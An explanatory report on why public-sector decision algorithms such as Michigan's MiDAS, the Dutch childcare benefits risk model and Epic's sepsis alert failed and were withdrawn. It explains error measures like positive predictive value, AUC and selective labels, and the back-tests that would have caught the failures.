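# Why public-sector algorithms were withdrawn after launch, and what testing and monitoring would have caught

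## What these systems do and how their accuracy is measured

Public agencies and hospitals use software to make decisions about people, or to help staff make them. The software may decide whether a claimant owes money to the state, which benefit applications a caseworker opens first, or which patient a nurse goes to see. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) calls these automated decision systems and defines them as technical systems "designed to help or replace human decision making". It found 61 that governments had paused or cancelled. The definition covers simple if-then rules and statistical models, whether the software advises staff or makes the decision itself.

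Withdrawal means ending the use of such a system, or of the one function that did the harm. Five cases are unusually well documented: a fraud detector in Michigan, a risk model in the Dutch benefits office, a sepsis alert in American hospitals, the formula that graded English school leavers in 2020, and a welfare screening tool in Amsterdam. All five had some testing before launch, but the tests covered narrower questions than the ones that mattered later.

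### Deciding, ranking and alerting

Some systems issue legally binding decisions without a person deciding the case, which is called auto-adjudication. Around 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for discrepancies in the records of people who had drawn unemployment benefits. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a suit by five claimants, the software could flag a case, send the claimant a questionnaire, find fraud, issue the notice and start collecting the debt from tax refunds and wages.

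England's exam regulator, Ofqual, also used software to make decisions, though with more human input. The government had cancelled the summer 2020 exams because of the pandemic, so teachers submitted an estimated grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. The method, set out in Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), predicted how many of each grade a school would have earned, based on its past results and its current students' performance in earlier exams. The rankings then helped determine which students' grades changed.

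Other systems rank cases so that staff can check the most suspicious ones. The Dutch benefits office, Dienst Toeslagen, ran a risk classification model every month on claims for childcare benefit and rent benefit. *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), a letter to parliament, describes the model. Each draft award received a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2. Staff checked the highest-scoring claims, as many as they had people for. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (Dienst Toeslagen, 2024) counts nearly 93,000 claims selected this way over the years, about 26,000 of them for childcare. The model never decided anyone's entitlement, but new applicants selected for a check got no money until it was over, which sometimes took months.

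Amsterdam's Smart Check sorted applications for social assistance in a similar way. According to the city's public register of algorithms, the tool used 15 data points to label an application "research-worthy" or not, and an employee then checked the result.

On paper, an alert is the lightest of these interventions. The Epic sepsis model estimates the risk that a hospital patient has or will soon develop sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It produces a new score every 15 minutes. At two public hospitals in Houston, a warning appeared when a doctor or nurse opened the chart of a patient whose score had reached 6. Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with electronic patient records, builds the model and keeps its workings proprietary. Both public and private hospitals use it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction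 Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites Epic's figures for August 2025, when 731 hospitals were running the second version, released in 2022, and more than 100 health care organisations still ran the first, from 2018.

| System | Operator | Job | In use | What the operator withdrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency | Decide whether a claimant committed fraud | 2013 to August 2015 (automated fraud decisions) | The automated fraud decisions only |
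| Risk classification model | Dienst Toeslagen, Netherlands | Rank benefit claims for manual checking | April 2013 to November 2019 | The whole model, formally in July 2020 |
| Epic sepsis model | Hundreds of US hospitals | Raise an alert | Version 1 from 2018, version 2 from 2022 | No general withdrawal; hospitals replaced version 1 one by one |
| 2020 grading model | Ofqual and the exam boards, England | Decide exam grades | 13 to 17 August 2020 (A levels) | The calculated grades, unless higher than the teacher's |
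| Smart Check | City of Amsterdam | Pick out welfare applications for investigation | April to July 2023 (pilot) | The whole system, after the pilot |

Two entries in the last column need explanation. MiDAS stayed in use but no longer made fraud decisions. Michigan Capitol Confidential, a news site, later reported on a state audit that found the agency still relied extensively on the software. In England, the government announced the reversal in *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades*, four days after A-level results came out. *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* (Taylor, 2020) confirmed that each student would get the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one.

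### Hand-written rules and learned models

The rules in such a system can come from people or from data. MiDAS, which the judge called "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", ran on chains of if-then rules that the agency called logic trees. Agency staff supplied the rules, and a contractor, FAST Enterprises, turned them into code.

The Dutch model's rules came from thousands of past claims that caseworkers had already judged correct or incorrect. Each judgement served as a label, the outcome a model is trained to predict and is scored against. In 2013 staff chose a set of indicators, such as income, debts and the distance between home and nursery. Training then identified which indicators separated correct claims from incorrect ones, and at what values. In the state secretary's example, if claims from parents who lived far from their nursery had contained more errors, the model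 might settle on a cut-off of 10 kilometres that no official had specified. The weights changed as new examples arrived, and an indicator that had lost its predictive value could drop out. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) uses the term self-learning algorithms for systems that change how they work from experience, without people programming each change.

Epic's model and Smart Check are learned models too. Ofqual's formula is harder to classify, because people designed it but its numbers came from past exam results.

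The worst failure among the five systems, Michigan's MiDAS, used only rules. Charette (2018), in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, put the number of people wrongly accused of fraud at more than 34,000 over about two years. Whether a system uses hand-written rules or a learned model matters more for how to test it than for how dangerous it is. Anyone with the authority to ask for a hand-written rule can read it before launch and object to it. Reading a learned model is much less informative, so testers have to check its outputs and count the errors.

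### Counting mistakes

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 benefit claims, 2% of them fraudulent, and runs a test that correctly flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and correctly leaves alone 90% of the honest ones. The numbers are invented. They sort the claims like this:

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

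The base rate is the share of the screened population who are true cases, here 200 out of 10,000, or 2%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 180 out of 200, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people who are not true cases that the system leaves unflagged, here 8,820 out of 9,800, also 90%. A false positive is a flagged person who is not a true case, and there are 980 of them. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who are true cases, here 180 out of 1,160, or about 16%.

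So a test that is right nine times out of ten about the guilty, and nine times out of ten about the innocent, is wrong about roughly five in every six people it flags. Nothing has malfunctioned. Ten per cent of a very large group is simply more people than 90% of a small one. In general,

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

and the formula makes it easy to see what would help. Catching every single fraudster would lift the PPV only to 17%. If the base rate were 20% instead of 2%, the same test would reach 69%. With the base rate stuck at 2%, specificity has to rise above 98% before a flagged person is more likely guilty than not. The overall share of correct answers is no guide at all, since this test gets 90% of claims right and a test that flagged nobody would get 98%.

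The same arithmetic applies to real systems. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) provides the figures for this table at the two Houston hospitals, using 145,885 emergency department visits in 2023 and the first version of the model. An alert counted as correct if sepsis followed within six hours. The alert fired in 7,183 visits and was correct in 550. It did not fire in 3,180 visits where the patient had sepsis. That gives a base rate of about 2.6%, a specificity of 95.3% and a PPV of 7.6%, so most alerts were false alarms. Sensitivity was only 14.7%, so most sepsis cases also went unflagged.

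The same study shows how much measured accuracy depends on the definition of a true case. When Ostermayer and colleagues counted sepsis at any point in the hospital stay, 1,703 alerts changed from false positives to true positives. The PPV rose to 31.4% and sensitivity to about 41%, although the software and the patients were the same. Part of that gain does not reflect prediction, because half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun. Readers of a published accuracy figure therefore need to know what counted as a correct alert, and within what time.

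How low a PPV an operator can accept depends on what happens to the people flagged. If the 980 honest claimants in the invented example each get a phone call, the agency has wasted some time and annoyed some people. If they lose a month's childcare benefit while a caseworker investigates, they suffer serious harm. If the flag alone decides the case, they are in debt for something they did not do.

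Learned models usually produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a case is flagged. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, so each threshold produces its own two-by-two table. Studies of these models routinely report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the probability that the model scores a random true case above a random non-case, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists external validations of the first version of Epic's sepsis model, which are tests on patients whose data were not used to build it. Their AUCs range from 0.47 to 0.83.

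AUC is useful for comparing models, but it leaves out the base rate. The invented fraud test has an AUC of 0.90 (counting ties as half) but a PPV of only 16%. Wong and colleagues found the same thing when they tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model at four health systems, setting the threshold at each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC, 0.92, against 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University. But an alert in Cleveland was less likely to be right, with a PPV of 20% against 26%, because only 1.8% of the visits in the analysis there involved sepsis, against 6.4% in Oregon.

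The invented table shows who is guilty, but a real agency learns this only about people it investigates. Investigating the people it flagged (the top row) is enough to estimate PPV. The agency cannot work out sensitivity, specificity or the base rate unless it also checks some of the 8,840 people it did not flag.

### The order of work, and two meanings of "it works"

A careful project follows a fairly standard sequence. The operator first writes a specification, which states what the software should do with each kind of case. A functional test checks that the finished software does this. A back-test runs the system on past cases whose outcomes staff already know, as Ofqual did with exam results from 2019. External validation repeats that test on data from a place or period not used to build the model. Next comes a pilot, a limited trial on live cases. Amsterdam stopped at this stage after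 finding that Smart Check was still not fair and effective, MIT Technology Review reported. After launch, monitoring measures inputs, outputs, errors and effects for as long as the system is in use. The sequence should also include withdrawal, though few specifications seem to plan for it.

Hospitals can also run the software silently, meaning it computes scores on live patients but nobody sees or acts on them. The four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied ran Epic's old version this way after switching their alerts to the new one, so the two versions could be compared on the same patients.

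Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly start using sepsis tools without first validating them on their own patients. The Houston hospitals switched on Epic's alerts in December 2022, and the study of how well the alerts worked covers the following year.

A functional test checks whether the software meets its specification. The back-test, external validation and pilot that follow are all forms of validation, which checks whether the outputs are right for the people and purpose the system will serve. Software can pass the functional test and still fail validation, because the specification itself may be wrong.

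The Dutch state secretary admitted something similar in the 2021 letter. Staff had evaluated how the model worked technically, how the claims it selected were handled and how much money it brought in. They did not think hard enough about its purpose or its output as a whole until the end of 2019, and the office never used the model after that.

In Michigan, a consultancy called CSG Government Solutions ran the project office for MiDAS. An agency manager said its main task was to keep the project on schedule and on budget and to make sure the software had the functions the agency had requested. Under one of the agency's rules, anyone who did not answer a questionnaire in time was found to have committed fraud. Fraud means misleading the agency on purpose, and the court found that nothing in MiDAS's programming could establish whether a claimant had done that. A tester could have confirmed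 that MiDAS returned a finding of fraud for every unanswered questionnaire without learning whether any of those claimants had lied.

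## Testing hand-written rules: Michigan's unemployment fraud system

MiDAS went live on 1 October 2013. By the time the agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, the system's rules had played some part in findings against 67,740 people, according to a state spreadsheet cited in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* (2020). The order is one of a series of rulings in the five claimants' lawsuit. The suit put the rules on the public record, so a claim can be traced through them to see what a test before launch would have had to check.

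### From a mismatch to a garnished wage

Unemployed people in Michigan report their earnings to the agency every two weeks. Employers separately report each worker's quarterly pay. MiDAS compared the two, going back six years, and flagged anyone who had drawn benefits in a quarter when an employer reported paying them. Other cases began with an employer's objection, for instance that the worker had quit and so had no right to benefits, and staff could open those files.

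After a flag came a questionnaire. Claimants who had chosen paperless contact got a generic email telling them to check their online account, with no hint that the message concerned fraud. The rest got a letter at the last address on file. The form asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, yes or no, and then asked, "Why do you believe you were entitled to benefits?" Eight answers followed. The dissent in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, a 2023 appeal ruling in the same case that FindLaw reproduces, sets out what each one led to:

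| Answer to the second question | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. Needed the money | Fraud |
| 2. Had not yet been paid when reporting | Repayment, no fraud |
| 3. Reported net pay instead of gross | Repayment, no fraud |
| 4. Did not understand how to report | Repayment, no fraud |
| 5. Thought the employer reported the earnings | Repayment, no fraud |
| 6. Someone else reported for me | Fraud |
| 7. Someone else filed my claim | Fraud |
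| 8. Other | Case leaves the automatic process |
| No answer in time | Fraud |

Claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper. The form did not warn them that failing to respond would count as fraud, although the agency's previous questionnaire had. Claimants who believed they were eligible for benefits could only tick "Other".

The decision usually came at night. The software moved the case of Kristen Mendyk, one of the plaintiffs, from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" within seconds, some time between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., according to the same court's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* (2020). MiDAS then issued three documents. Two had the same title and form number, but one gave the agency's reason for thinking it had overpaid, while the other accused the claimant of intentional deception without giving a reason. The third was a bill for the benefits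 plus a penalty of twice the overpayment if the overpayment was under $500 and four times if it was more. Interest ran at 1% a month. Stephen Geskey, a senior agency lawyer, said that no other state had a penalty that high and that most charged 10 to 15%.

Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS sent a demand letter, and if they did not pay, it intercepted their state and federal tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency garnished their wages. The agency collected $5,983.71 from Mendyk in these ways between May 2014 and July 2016.

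### Where intent should have come in

Under Michigan law, fraud requires an overpayment and an intentional, material misstatement or omission that caused it. MiDAS had some evidence of overpayment, though its quality varied. Its only evidence of intent was which of eight listed answers the claimant chose, if the claimant chose one. Answering "No" to the question about false information had no effect, and the program ignored any written explanation unless the claimant had also picked option 8. Two of the answers that led to a fraud finding, that someone else had reported or filed for the claimant, could mean that a relative had helped. Many honest unemployed people would also give the answer "I needed the money."

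The US Department of Labor reviewed Michigan's practice in 2015 and reported that most of the intentional-misrepresentation cases it examined came from unreturned questionnaires.

Michelle Davison's case shows how little an agency can learn from an unreturned form. In October 2014 the agency mailed her a questionnaire at an address in Flint that she had probably left by then. A notice sent there two weeks later came back as undeliverable. In December she phoned to give a new address, a homeless shelter. The agency did not resend the questionnaire, and in January 2015 it found that she had committed fraud. An examiner made that finding, but staff used the same logic trees as the software. Davison admitted that she did not check her mail consistently, and her online account had frequent logins in that period, so she may have neglected the form, or she may never have seen it. Either way, the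 agency could not tell from the missing form whether she had lied about her earlier claim.

### Income spreading

A quarterly wage report gives one total for 13 weeks. The agency asked employers for a weekly breakdown, and when an employer did not supply one, MiDAS divided the total by 13 and treated the result as the claimant's wage for each week. The court calls this income spreading. An employer's failure to reply counted against the claimant, just as the claimant's own failure to reply to the questionnaire did.

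Spreading a quarter's wages evenly across its weeks is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every week. But people who have both wages and unemployment benefits in one quarter have often lost or found a job partway through it. For them, the average is too high for the weeks they didn't work and too low for the weeks they did.

Khadija Cole, another plaintiff, drew benefits from March to June 2014. The agency's notice recorded wages of $733.45 in each of the 13 weeks from 5 April to 28 June, a total of $9,534.85 for the quarter. It also recorded an overpayment of $362 in each week, a total of $4,706. The penalty was four times that, $18,824.

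A hypothetical claimant with the same quarterly earnings is out of work for eight weeks, claims $362 a week and truthfully reports no income. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns $1,906.97 a week for the last five weeks of the quarter.

| | Weeks 1–8 | Weeks 9–13 | Whole quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual weekly wage | $0 | $1,906.97 | $9,534.85 |
| Weekly wage after spreading | $733.45 | $733.45 | $9,534.85 |
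| Weekly benefit | $362 | $0 | $2,896 |
| Actual overpayment | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Overpayment after spreading | $362 a week | $0 | $2,896 |

Her quarterly wages are enough to flag her. Spreading them across the quarter makes it look as if she hid $733.45 a week for eight weeks. If the agency disallowed her whole benefit, as it did Cole's, and she missed the questionnaire, she would owe $2,896 plus a penalty of $11,584, even though everything she reported was true. The dissent in the 2023 appeal describes the same thing happening to Suzette Heathcote, who tried to join the lawsuit.

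Cole's case is less clear. She alleges that the agency spread her income across the quarter, and the identical weekly figures support this, although a fixed salary would look the same. She also drew benefits in all 13 weeks. If her employer's total was right and she earned it in that quarter, she worked in at least some of the weeks she claimed for, and spreading would have enlarged a real overpayment. If she had worked five weeks, for example, the overpayment would have been at most $1,810. In March 2017, while in bankruptcy, she admitted fraud and signed a consent judgment, a settlement that a court enters as its own ruling. Someone in bankruptcy might sign one for reasons other than guilt, so it does not establish how the agency arrived at $733.45.

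The district court called it "neither fair nor impartial" to find fraud based only on a conflict with averaged earnings, but it did not object to using averages to decide whom to investigate. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the agency's reasons for reversing 6,872 fraud findings in cases with some staff involvement. Averaged quarterly wages were the reason for 72% of the reversals.

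### What the 93% counted

The best-known figure about MiDAS, a 93% error rate, comes from an earlier review of cases the computer had decided by itself. In 2016, reviewers re-examined 22,427 findings, upholding 1,462 and overturning 20,965 (Associated Press, 2017). The positive predictive value, the measure used in the previous section, was about 6.5%.

An error here means a fraud finding that the state reversed on review. Some of those claimants may still have reported something incorrectly. Mendyk, for instance, conceded that she had misreported her wages but said it was a mistake. A claimant in her position owes money, but the finding of fraud is wrong unless someone can show intent.

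A reversal does not prove that the claimant was honest. Under a 2017 court settlement, the agency reviewed all its fraud findings from the MiDAS period, and examiners overturned every one that rested on an unanswered questionnaire. Some of those claimants may well have lied. It is unclear from the rulings whether the 2016 reviewers followed the same rule. The 93% reversal rate is therefore good evidence that the findings lacked support, but weaker evidence of how many claimants were innocent.

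Accounts also differ on who reviewed the cases. FOX 17 (2016), a local television station, reported that the agency did so itself. The plaintiffs' complaint credited the state's Auditor General, according to the district court's *Opinion and Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions* (2018), and the 2023 dissent does the same. The dissent adds that the figure "has since been called in to question", without giving a reason. The 93% figure is more convincing if the agency produced it, because an agency reviewing its own decisions has an incentive to find fewer errors.

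Those 22,427 cases were not a random sample, so the rate does not carry over to all 53,633 fraud cases that the system flagged, a total reported in Michigan Public's *State review*. The agency announced the end of the full review in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), and SBAM, the state's small business association, published the breakdown. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings resolved by computer, or about 34,000, and 44% of the 22,589 findings that involved an investigator.

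The share of decisions counted as automated depends on the definition. By SBAM's figures, the computer resolved 64% of the cases, but at the time of the settlement the agency estimated that only about 14.8% were auto-adjudicated under the definition used by the plaintiffs in that suit.

Some findings may have been wrong because MiDAS lacked information that the claimant had already given. The evidence is in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* (2017), a reprint of a *Detroit Free Press* investigation based on public records. In a 2014 case, the agency's representative told an appeal judge that Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, had correctly reported quitting his job less than two months before MiDAS came online. The judge blamed a glitch in the new system. CSG, the consultancy that managed the project, wrote in May 2014 that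 source documents for cases carried over from the old computer were often no longer available. MiDAS also could not read some new paperwork, such as a form that Nathan Gazza faxed to the agency, which went into a separate filing system.

The software could therefore treat a claimant who had answered the agency as if they had not responded. The newspaper's records don't show how many findings were wrong for this reason, and the agency would neither confirm nor deny that the data import had failed. Averaged wages and unanswered questionnaires are much better documented as causes of wrong findings.

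### What the project checked, and the test it lacked

Ordinary software testing should catch a bad import. Testers can load 50 old claims that have an answer in the file and check whether the answer appears on the screen. The other faults were in the specification, which MiDAS implemented as written. The state's request for proposals, quoted in the district court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* (2021), required software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention" and issue decisions when one side had not answered. CSG tracked the schedule, the budget and whether the requested functions were there. After launch, FAST, the company that built the software, had to make sure that it would "do what it's expected to do". Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became the agency's director in April 2014, later testified that despite some hiccups "it did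 what we thought it was to do".

She was probably right about that, but it was a test of the wrong thing. The rulings describe no occasion before launch when anyone checked the software's findings against cases that a person had investigated. The closest thing on record is testimony from the project's head, Clay Tierney, that he and Geskey had looked into a complaint that the agency treated all overpayments as fraud, and "did not find that to be the case". The ruling gives no figures from that inquiry. Geskey testified that he recommended against the logic trees but never reviewed whether income spreading was legal.

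Before MiDAS, examiners decided these cases, and their decisions could have served as a benchmark for the new rules. The project had already dismissed that benchmark. CSG advised changing a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because the penalty seemed too harsh. If experienced staff find much less fraud than a proposed rule does, either the staff are too lenient or the rule is wrong. CSG assumed the staff were too lenient, and the agency never tested whether the rule was wrong.

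The missing test was a back-test against investigated cases, and it needed no special technology:

1. Run the rules on closed claims from before October 2013, and draw at random 50 that come out as fraud because the questionnaire went unanswered, 50 because of answers 1, 6 or 7, and 50 that depend on spread wages.
2. Give the files, without the software's result, to two examiners working separately. They establish what the claimant earned each week, what the claimant reported and why, and they phone the claimant and get the payroll records where the file is thin.
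3. Count, for each group, how many of the software's fraud findings both examiners would sign.
4. Compare that with a pass mark that the agency wrote down beforehand.

Fifty cases per group are enough to detect an error rate this high. If 47 out of 50 findings failed, the true error rate would very likely lie between 84% and 98%. At half a day per case, two examiners would need about 15 weeks to check all 150 cases, for a system that cost $47 million. They could have stopped after the first group. Keeping the groups separate matters because an average across them could hide one rule that almost always fails. Fresh investigation also addresses CSG's worry about lenient staff, since a payroll record is the same whoever reads it.

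The reasons for the later reversals suggest such a test would have worked. In 15% of them, the agency had managed to contact the claimant and learned something new.

The agency could have tested income spreading even more easily, without phoning anyone, because some employers did send weekly breakdowns. It could have added those weeks up to a quarterly total, divided the total by 13, and counted how many weeks of apparent overpayment the real figures contradicted. The result would not have been exact, since employers who keep tidy weekly records may differ from those who don't, but it would have been enough to show that the method produces false findings of overpayment for people who change jobs.

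Someone assigned to check the logic trees against the statute before launch could have found the defect concerning intent without any data.

### Robodebt

Australia made the same averaging mistake on a larger scale. From 2015 to 2019, a federal scheme known as Robodebt compared welfare recipients' income reports with their tax records. Recipients reported earnings every fortnight, but the tax office held an annual figure. If recipients did not produce payslips to explain a mismatch, the scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and used the average to calculate a debt.

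Someone who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then loses the job has an annual income of A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would show A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when the person had no work. Michigan's quarterly averaging would not have flagged this worker if the job had ended on the last day of a quarter. Annual averaging produces errors for more people because a job change is more likely within a year than within a quarter.

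Robodebt affected far more people than MiDAS, though it did not label them as fraudsters by default, as MiDAS did. When the Federal Court of Australia approved a class-action settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at more than A$1.7 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. A Royal Commission, the country's highest form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the launch, that averaging might not be consistent with social security law, but the scheme went ahead anyway.

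### Who answered for the rules

In the Michigan lawsuit, FAST and CSG both argued that the agency alone was responsible. Tierney testified that the agency had exclusive control of the logic trees. FAST said it had coded in good faith what the state told it to code, and CSG said it had only given advice. CSG was partly right. It had proposed that MiDAS recommend decisions for an examiner to review and that the questionnaire state plainly that it concerned fraud, but the agency did neither. However, CSG had also recommended prorating earnings where neither the employer nor the claimant supplied usable figures, and the state had relied on CSG's expertise to write the request for proposals that demanded full automation.

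In 2021 the district court kept both companies in the case. It held that a jury could find that each had helped cause the harm, and noted that FAST had contracted to supply notices that met legal requirements for delivery. It also rejected the good-faith defence, because Michigan law already required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims and determine the facts.

In June 2023 the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled, two to one, that the two remaining agency officials, Moffett-Massey and Geskey, had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. By then the district court had refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected, and only four individual claims were left. The agency had not cut off benefits that any of the four were still receiving. It took their money months or years later,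 after notices and a period for appeal, and the majority knew of no earlier case that clearly made such a procedure unlawful. The majority did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional. The dissenting judge thought a jury should hear the evidence, since the fraud finding itself was the injury and the questionnaire was the only process before that finding.

The majority wrote that it makes no sense to let a computer program make fraud findings that depend on a person's intent, and it was equally critical of income spreading. The claims against FAST and CSG were still pending when the court ruled, nearly eight years after the agency turned off the automatic decisions.

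## Checking what a model was trained to predict: the Dutch childcare benefits model

A tester could read Michigan's rules before launch, but the Dutch benefits office's risk classification model learned its rules from caseworkers' past judgements. A tester therefore had to ask which claims staff had examined, why they had picked those claims, and why they had marked some incorrect.

Childcare benefit pays part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. According to Amnesty International, families on low incomes can get back up to 96% of the cost and those on high incomes a third. The office pays in advance and works out the final entitlement after the year ends, so an unnoticed mistake can leave parents with a growing debt.

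### How the model ranked claims

The project started from an existing risk model. Koemans, one of the project's managers, told a parliamentary inquiry that his assignment included making that model self-learning, by using training cases to estimate a statistical model (Tweede Kamer, 2023).

*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), a report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives the best description of the resulting model. Training on correct and incorrect claims produced a scorecard that assigned points to each value of a few dozen indicators. Every month the model applied the scorecard to all draft awards and turned each total into a score between 0 and 1. Caseworkers then checked the highest-scoring claims against the legal conditions, without knowing why the model had picked them. In the meantime, new applicants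 waited for their money, and existing claimants kept their old amount without the increase they had asked for.

Accounts of the cut-off differ. An employee told the authority that caseworkers received the top 100 claims. The office wrote that in principle it checked every claim scoring above 0.8 and filled up with the next highest-scoring claims. The office's own count of 26,054 childcare selections from 2014 to 2019 averages about 370 a month, so 100 cannot have been the rule throughout.

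One indicator was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". The May 2018 scorecard gave 8 points for one answer and minus 1 for the other, with a missing or unknown nationality also scoring 8. The office's director told the authority that lacking Dutch nationality raised the risk, so the 8 points presumably went to foreign applicants. People with a second nationality counted as Dutch, and the model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities.

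The Ministerie van Financiën gave parliament two reasons for including the indicator. One was the "Bulgarian fraud", in which a gang registered people from Bulgaria at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. The other was that staff had found more mistakes in foreigners' claims. However, a foreigner's right to benefits depends on lawful residence, and the authority found no indicator for that in the model. It concluded that the office could have used less intrusive data and that the indicator was unlawful and discriminatory.

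The government told Amnesty that taking citizenship into account did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty rejected this, and the scorecard supports Amnesty, because two otherwise identical claims got different scores depending on the applicant's nationality.

*Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* (2022), which the ministry sent to parliament, compared the childcare claimants whom staff checked on the model's advice with everyone who received the benefit, averaged over 2015 to 2019:

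| | Selected claimants | All claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Applicant's annual income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Monthly working hours needed to justify the childcare claimed | 147 | 57 |
| Distance from home to childcare | 1.4 km | 0.8 km |

By these figures, the model was roughly six times as likely to select a claimant without Dutch nationality as one with it. The table cannot show how much of this difference came from the citizenship indicator, because foreign claimants may also have differed in income or family situation. The ministry considered it impossible to isolate one indicator's effect, since the weights kept changing and the indicators interacted. It added that changing one characteristic of a selected claimant would probably still have left them in the highest-risk group. That is plausible for the very highest scores,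 but much less so for claims near the cut-off, where a few points could change whether a claim was selected.

The ministry also argued that people on low incomes receive the largest benefits and so risk the largest debts. But the model predicted whether a claim contained a mistake, not how much money was at stake. The size of the benefit explains the pattern only if larger claims are more likely to contain a mistake.

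Much of the early record is missing. The office documented no training run before March 2016, although it said it had used the citizenship indicator since 2013. The 2022 analysis could not include 2013, and the indicator values for 2014 could no longer be retrieved.

### What counted as an incorrect claim

Staff could mark a claim incorrect without suspecting fraud. The Ministerie van Financiën explained in its letter of 8 December 2021 that the office applied the law strictly until October 2019. If information was missing, or a parent had not paid a small part of their own contribution to the nursery, caseworkers could treat the entire claim as unjustified. For example, if one parent received €9,000 and paid the nursery €50 too little, and another received €9,000 for a child who never went there, both claims could enter the training data as incorrect.

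Unanswered letters were another source of incorrect claims. *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* (2024) gives the outcomes of the 26,054 childcare selections. Staff stopped the benefit in 39% of them, reduced it in 24%, left it unchanged in 30% and raised it in 7%. They wrote to ask for evidence in 18,306 cases and received none in 7,946 of them (43%). They sent no reminder in 13,899 cases, and stopped the benefit in 6,699 of those.

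In its November 2021 letter, the ministry acknowledged that the office had wrongly corrected benefits when parents did not send documents or when the office itself failed to register them properly. If these outcomes went into the training data unchanged, the model learned partly to predict which parents would not send documents and whose documents the office would fail to register properly.

The ministry singled out the parent's own contribution as an indicator that often separated correct claims from incorrect ones, because staff found more mistakes where the contribution was small. Parents on low incomes pay the smallest contributions, so their high scores may reflect trouble producing receipts as much as claims for money they were not owed.

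Staff cut or stopped 63% of the childcare benefits the model selected, an apparent positive predictive value of 63%, compared with about 6.5% for Michigan's automated fraud findings. But that figure depends on the strict rules, and judging the model also requires knowing how many randomly chosen claims would have failed the same checks. If half of them would have failed, the model was only slightly better than random selection.

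### How a model passes its own test

An invented example shows how a model can learn a difference that does not exist. Groups A and B each submit 10,000 claims, and 5% of each group's claims contain a mistake. Staff check a random 10% of group A's claims and a random 30% of group B's, and they find every mistake in the claims they check.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10,000 | 10,000 |
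| Claims with a mistake | 500 | 500 |
| Claims checked | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Mistakes on record | 50 | 150 |
| Mistakes on record per 100 claims | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Mistakes on record per 100 checked claims | 5 | 5 |

The other 16,000 claims have no recorded outcome because nobody checked them, a gap researchers call selective labels. If the developers treat every unchecked claim as correct, group B looks three times as risky as group A, and the model gives group B higher scores.

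Developers usually test a model on held-out data, records they set aside before training. If they hold out half of these claims at random, that half will contain about 25 recorded mistakes from group A and 75 from group B, so group B will again look three times as risky. A model that uses only a claim's group gets an AUC of about 0.63 on the held-out records. Measured against the true mistakes, its AUC is 0.5, no better than chance. Testing on the held-out half cannot reveal the error because its recorded mistakes come from the same lopsided checks.

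The last row of the table shows a simple remedy: count mistakes only among the claims that staff checked. This works here because staff chose claims at random within each group. Suppose instead that in group B they followed tips and checked the most suspicious claims, finding 300 mistakes in 3,000 and missing the other 200 among the 7,000 claims they didn't check. Then 10% of the checked claims in group B would be wrong, against 5% in group A, although the true rates are still equal. Held-out data would show this false difference too.

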